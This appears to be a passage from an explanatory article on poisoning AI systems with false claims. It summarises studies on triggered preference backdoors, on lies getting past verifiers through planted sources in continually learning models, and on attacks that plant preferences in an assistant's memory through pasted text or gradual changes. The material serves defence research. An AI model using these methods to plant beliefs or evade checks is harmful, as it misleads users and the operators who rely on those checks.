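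Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned datasets, which an ordinary user of a large service could not supply. The attack is more realistic against a company that buys a whole dataset from one supplier. Provenance records would help such a company find and remove that dataset once it noticed a problem. However, Baracaldo and colleagues' test might not detect the poisoning, because a model can prefer one country without losing accuracy.

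Questioning the finished model can work better. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a second model flagged the answers as suspicious every time, compared with 30 percent of the time for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. They recommend combining provenance checks, checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

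### Learning from a stream of claims

A continually updated language model could also check each claim before learning it. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) tested several such checks on three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The main stream of claims mixed 400 true facts about invented people with two kinds of lies. Some were about other details of the invented people, such as their professions, and the rest contradicted real facts that the model had already learned. The claims arrived in random order in groups of 16, and the model trained on those that passed the checks.

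The first check was surprise, which recent research uses to select useful data for continual learning. For a claim with n tokens, it is

−(1/n) × Σ ln(probability the model gives each token).

The model learned from a claim if its surprise exceeded 1, meaning the typical probability per token was below about 37 percent. Like recency weighting, this rule favours news over what the model has already learned, but it ignores the age of a claim.

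A lie about a known fact is surprising to a model because it contradicts what the model has learned. Learners that selected claims by surprise absorbed 84 to 93 percent of lies, depending on how many were in the stream. They absorbed 99 to 100 percent of lies about known facts and 68 to 86 percent of lies about invented people. In a comparison with random selection, about a quarter of the claims each learner trained on were lies, so selecting by surprise did not filter them out. It also led learners to absorb 99.5 percent of lies about known facts, compared with 88.9 percent under random selection.

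Requiring a verifier to approve each claim helped only to the extent that the verifier was accurate. With a simulated verifier that was right 60 percent of the time, 22 percent of the learned claims were lies. At 90 percent accuracy, that share fell to 5 percent. The model learned nearly every lie that the verifier approved and few other lies.

Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected their main protection to come from a test after each training step. It measured the model's knowledge of unrelated facts and undid the step if too much had been lost. The test hardly changed the share of lies among the learned claims, because a lie about one fact barely affects the others. With a verifier that was right 70 percent of the time, it also cut the share of new facts learned from 67 to 40 percent.

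Another check held back any claim that strongly contradicted the original model's answer. It caught about three quarters of lies about facts the model knew, without a verifier. But when the researchers added 100 genuine updates to facts the model knew, the check held back about three quarters of those too. Given one lie and one genuine update, it would have ranked the lie as more suspicious 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

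The researchers then let a claim through if a trusted source confirmed it. The table shows results for the smallest model, with a verifier that was right 90 percent of the time and with trusted sources available for half the claims.

| Checks in addition to surprise | Genuine updates learned | Lies about known facts absorbed | Lies per 1,000 learned claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 90% | 18% | 44 |
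| Verifier and contradiction check | 24% | 7% | 32 |
| Both, plus trusted sources | 62% | 9% | 24 |

With trusted sources for every claim, the full system learned 98 percent of the updates, and only 18 of every 1,000 learned claims were lies. The sources were perfect by design, however, so no lie could use them to get around the verifier. When an attacker planted matching sources for 10 percent of the lies about known facts, some lies did get around it, and the number of lies rose from 23 to 35 per 1,000 learned claims. With planted sources for 30 percent of the lies, the number reached 65, compared with 41 for the verifier alone in the same runs.

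When 30 percent of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates the model learned fell from 63 to 48 percent, but no additional false claims got through.

Two real language models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, made different mistakes from the simulated verifier. They approved at most 6 percent of the lies about known facts, but they also rejected every true new fact that had no source. Even when given a trusted source, they accepted only 30 to 40 percent of genuine updates, because they usually relied on their existing knowledge despite instructions to treat the source as correct. Letting sourced claims skip the models' check more than doubled the share of updates learned, to about 47 percent.

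An attacker with a copy of the original model can also choose lies that the model does not strongly contradict. Only 23 percent of lies about known facts met this condition, but each was 4.4 times as likely as the average lie about a known fact to pass both the contradiction check and a real verifier.

The models were small and the claims were single facts, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot. The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of a burst, because the lies were scattered throughout the stream. Its most useful result for operators is probably that the contradiction check could barely distinguish lies from genuine updates, even without a carefully timed attack.

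### Changed preferences or planted ones

An AI assistant that remembers its user has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose it has stored that the user likes detailed explanations, then reads that they now prefer short ones. The user may have changed their mind or been sarcastic, or the statement may have come from a malicious document. Storing the new preference changes the assistant's memory but not the underlying model's parameters.

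Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit on any rule that looks only at how long ago the old preference was last confirmed and which channel the new claim came through. Against the attacker who best imitates a genuine change,

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

δ measures how different genuine and planted claims look on those two features, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If δ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 20 percent of planted claims must reject at least half of genuine ones. If δ is 0, the rule does no better than guessing.

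Their system, CAPTURE, therefore also uses the history of the conversation. A small trained model decides whether to keep the old belief, add the new one, restrict it to one setting, replace the old belief, hold the claim back or ask the user. The assistant cannot use a held-back claim, and the system deletes it after about two weeks if nothing confirms it.

In CAPTURE, confidence also decays at different rates for different kinds of information. Without new evidence, it halves in about 69 days for a stable preference, 7 days for a project-specific preference and 1.4 days for a passing goal. CAPTURE replaces a stable preference only after repeated strong evidence, so a single sentence is not enough.

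The researchers compared CAPTURE with simpler rules on 480 artificial conversation histories. The recency rule relied on recent statements, and the provenance rule accepted changes only from the user's own channel.

| Result | Recency | Provenance | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes followed | 85.7% | 74.1% | 83.5% |
| Attacks that changed a response | 51.6% | 20.0% | 11.5% |
| Same, when the user pasted in the attacker's text | 49.2% | 43.6% | 17.5% |
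| Same, when the attacker adapted to the defence | Not tested | 22.1% | 24.7% |

CAPTURE followed nearly as many genuine changes as the recency rule did and was much harder to poison. The provenance rule did badly when the user copied a malicious passage into the conversation, because the record correctly listed the user as the source of the text but could not show who had written it.

Much of CAPTURE's advantage came from its training examples. A simpler system that learned from the same labels allowed 15.9 percent of attacks. CAPTURE was also no longer clearly more secure than the provenance rule when the attacker used CAPTURE's published parameters to choose the most convincing wording. Their 2.6-point difference in that test was within the margin of error, although CAPTURE still followed more genuine changes.

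Attacks written by 12 outsiders who had not seen the system succeeded 18.3 percent of the time against CAPTURE and 26.3 percent against the provenance rule. This suggests that CAPTURE had learned something more general than the style of the researchers' own attacks. Of the original attacks that succeeded, about half used text the user had pasted in. Another 21 percent repeated a small change over many turns. This looks much like a gradual change of mind, and Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem.

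### New sources with new claims

A personal assistant can ask its user whether a preference has changed, and the user usually knows. A report of a new parcel scam is harder to verify because a genuine victim and an attacker may both have new accounts, no record of accuracy and a claim that contradicts older data.

Requiring a track record doesn't fully separate attackers from genuine users. If an account's reports count only after 90 days of good behaviour, a genuine victim who joined yesterday can't be counted in time, while an attacker can prepare accounts three months early or buy old ones. The rule still stops attackers who cannot plan ahead, so it may suit a system that rarely needs urgent information from new users.

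Requiring confirmation from several sources is faster, but it only helps if the sources are independent. Suppose each source has a 10 percent chance of backing a given false claim. Three independent sources would all back it 0.1 percent of the time. If one party runs all three, the chance is still 10 percent. Metales and Grabenheinrich propose holding new claims in erasable storage until enough independent chains of reports confirm them. Copies would not count. They have not tested this, and identifying copies raises the problem of linking accounts again.

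The operator of the mail filter could get better evidence by phoning the parcel company or following the payment link in a safe environment. The attacker cannot create this evidence just by opening more accounts. Either check might take an hour, though, and in the meantime the filter has to deliver the messages or block them.
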